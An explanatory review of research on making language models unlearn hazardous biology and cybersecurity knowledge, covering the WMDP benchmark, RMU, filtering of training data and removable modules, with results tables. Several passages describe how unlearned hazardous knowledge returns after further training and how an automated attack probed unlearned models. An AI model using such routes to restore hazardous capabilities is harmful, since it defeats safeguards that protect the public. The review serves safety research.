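Some of the knowledge that developers want models to unlearn is dangerous. Knowing how a virus spreads, for example, could help somebody develop a weapon, though it could also help them develop a vaccine. If language models lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, a limited intervention might remove the dangerous details and leave the rest of biology intact. But a model that still understands biology may need little further training to learn those details again. Unlearned knowledge does often return, though the main reason seems to be that the unlearning never removed it.

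### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Much of this research uses 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions are a stand-in for truly hazardous knowledge. Experts set them at a level between textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, and information that would directly help an attacker.

The researchers also developed an unlearning method that later papers call RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains the model on hazardous and ordinary text to minimise

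‖*h*(hazardous) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(ordinary) − *h*₀(ordinary)‖²

where *h* is the activations at one layer and *h*₀ is what they were before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, *u*, by an amount that *c* controls. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were, and α sets its importance. In an earlier version, called CUT, the push followed the difference between the activations for "You are a novice" and "You are an expert". *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to what they represent. Nothing in the formula separates a dangerous detail from the general biology in the same passage.

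Li and colleagues used CUT to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The results are corrected for guessing.

| Questions | Zephyr: before | Zephyr: after | Zephyr: share kept | Yi: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 11% | 12% |
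| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | None | 9% |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 98% | 90% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | None | 20% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 66% | 36% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 88% | 64% |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 96% | 92% |

College biology survived, which supports the hope that developers can remove dangerous details and keep the science. But the models also lost nearly all of their introductory virology, which is more general than the knowledge the researchers meant to remove. The method seems to have removed a topic at every level of detail. The second term of the formula also protected Wikipedia text, which could explain why more distant subjects survived.

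The researchers found even greater damage to a neighbouring subject when they removed law from Zephyr. The model's score on jurisprudence, which they meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, or to 16% of its original value after correction for guessing. Jurisprudence, the theory of law, is hardly more specialised than the professional and international law they targeted. Removing physics, by contrast, barely affected mathematics.

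### How far the damage spreads

*PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured damage at different distances from the target. It grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets, each with 50 passages from a single topic. Two models unlearned each set separately and were then tested for perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

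Unlearning the passages through gradient ascent raised Llama 3.1's perplexity to 5.2 times its original level on the passages themselves, 3.8 times on other text about the same topic, and 2.4 times on text about other topics. On a logarithmic scale, perplexity rose about 81% as much on the same topic as on the passages, and about 54% as much on other topics. The three kinds of text ranked in the same order for both models and all three unlearning methods, although the two methods other than gradient ascent did far less damage.

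The model's answers changed less. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget sets, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. The model could therefore still answer most of the questions about the target that it could answer before, and it lost only slightly more nearby knowledge than distant knowledge.

Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning, mostly from how the forget set compared with the test passages in meaning, vocabulary and length. For Llama with gradient ascent, their best predictor explained 71% of the variation in relative damage on a held-out topic.

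As in RippleBench, the test material varied in topic but not in level of detail, so these results can't show whether unlearning harms specific knowledge before general knowledge.

### Protecting harmless knowledge next to the target

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) tried to protect the harmless knowledge. The method records a model's activations on harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, then changes the weights only in directions that the harmless questions hardly use, much as AlphaEdit does for neighbouring facts.

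One version of the method lowered the Granite model's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 38.4% to 28.1% and its MMLU score from 52.4% to 32.3%. After correction for guessing, the model kept 23% of its hazardous knowledge and 27% of its general knowledge, so the removal was barely selective. The most selective result with a sizeable loss was on Gemma, which kept 62% of its hazardous knowledge and 77% of its general knowledge.

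On Qwen3.5, the method reduced the model's compliance with hazardous requests much more than its hazardous knowledge. Compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but the score on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti also reports 100% "accuracy" on harmless questions, but this means only that the model didn't refuse them, not that its answers were correct. The method appeared to resist relearning, but there was almost nothing to regain because it had lowered the multiple-choice score by only about one point.

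### What multiple-choice scores can hide

A model that doesn't know a specific fact can use general knowledge to rule out implausible options, which makes it more likely to choose the right answer. It can also exploit the way the questions are written. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

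A model that had lost only the dangerous details should still be able to use such clues and its general knowledge of biology. Zephyr scored 29.3% after unlearning, so CUT seems to have disrupted its ability to process the questions at all. Li and colleagues also used an automated attack to try to force hazardous answers out of Yi. The original model answered fluently, but the unlearned model produced gibberish. A person who had forgotten the details but remembered the general science would more likely give a vague answer.

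MMLU's biology questions can't show whether a model loses specific knowledge before general knowledge. They ask about different facts from the hazardous questions, not broader versions of the same ones, and many of those facts are just as detailed. A fair test would ask about the same organism or process at several levels of detail, perhaps in a harmless subject such as bird anatomy.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

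Li and colleagues found some evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone. They trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. But when they trained another unlearned model on more cybersecurity text, its score on hazardous questions recovered. The extra training could have taught the model the facts again, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the model had kept them.

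A later experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to three newer models and then trained them on ordinary instruction-following examples with the life-science material removed. The scores are for hazardous biology.

| Model | Original | After RMU | After further training | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
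| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% | 64% |

The models can hardly have learned so many specialised facts from material that left out the life sciences. Most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, and RMU had only made it inaccessible. The order of recovery also differs from that in a linear network that has lost units. Retraining such a network restores broad distinctions but leaves many fine ones missing, whereas general training brought back detailed facts in these models.

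So these results support the worry that unlearning is easy to undo, but not the idea that general knowledge is what makes it easy. Testing that idea requires models that know general biology but never learned the hazardous details.

### Leaving the details out of training

O'Brien and colleagues made such models by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, without documents that contained two or more words or phrases from a list of specialised biology terms. This strong filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. In a weaker version, they used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones.

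The researchers tested the model's knowledge of hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored the probability of each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
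| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

With the weaker filter, the model scored half as far above chance on multiple choice as the unfiltered model did, but only 16% as far when the answers were scored separately. General biology and test-taking shortcuts probably explain some of the difference. MMLU scores hardly changed, so a model can have good general knowledge without these details. This is the best support for the hope of removing a hazardous capability while keeping the science around it, although the filter prevented the model from learning the details instead of removing them afterward.

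Results from the filtered models are also evidence against the idea that general knowledge makes details easy to regain. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of specialised biology text. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their scores on hazardous knowledge at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. But the filtered models were weak by current standards, and a more capable model might fill in missing details more easily.

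General knowledge did let the filtered models use details supplied in the prompt. They answered hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering therefore offers little protection if a model can search for the missing information, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find it too.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

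Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of knowledge a developer wants to offer. The developer can instead train one model so that chosen knowledge collects in weights they can later delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology could be removed afterwards. They reserved some attention heads and MLP units for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the model ran without those weights on text labelled as something else. Text with uncertain labels could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

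They then measured how much biology text each version of the model needed to regain the original level of performance on biology.

| How the researchers removed biology | Tokens needed to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

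Comparing the two filtered models also tests whether surviving knowledge makes lost knowledge easy to regain. The model that had learned medicine and chemistry needed only 8% less biology text than the one that hadn't, so knowledge of neighbouring subjects seems to have helped very little. But the target was all of biology, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowing general biology would help with learning its details.

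In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. As model size increased, models trained on filtered data fell further behind models trained on all the data in the removed subjects, while the gap in other subjects stayed small. If general knowledge were enough to work out the missing details, the gap in the removed subjects should have shrunk as models got larger. However, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

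Leaving out a topic did much less harm in an experiment with children's stories. For one missing topic, the filtered model predicted stories on that topic as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through training. Stories on different topics share most of their language, so a model can predict much of a story on a topic it has never seen.

#### Moving knowledge after training

Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In each layer, they copied eight experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training then concentrated the hazardous knowledge in the copies and tended to remove it from the original experts. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a mild form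 of RMU to the remaining model.

They compared this with applying the same mild RMU directly to the original model. For Intern-S2, the results for biology were as follows:

| Questions | RMU alone | Experts deleted, then RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Hazardous biology, after further training | 81.0% | 64.6% |
| Ten biology and health subjects in MMLU | 85.8% | 68.2% |
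| All other MMLU subjects | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Before further training, the two versions did about equally badly on hazardous biology. The version that later regained less of this knowledge had also lost much more of the harmless science around it, but almost nothing elsewhere. The model probably uses the same experts for hazardous biology as for biology in general, so weakening and copying those experts would affect both.

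Gemma 4 fits this pattern. RMU lowered its biology and health scores about as much as deleting the experts did, and Gemma also regained less after RMU than the other two models. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that good scores on neighbouring subjects after RMU partly reflect hazardous knowledge that is still in the model.

Jin and colleagues emphasise a lower figure for Intern-S2, 55.0% after further training. They got this figure by keeping the removable experts attached during that training, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge, and deleting them afterwards. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but somebody who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so 64.6% is a better guide to what ordinary further training would restore.
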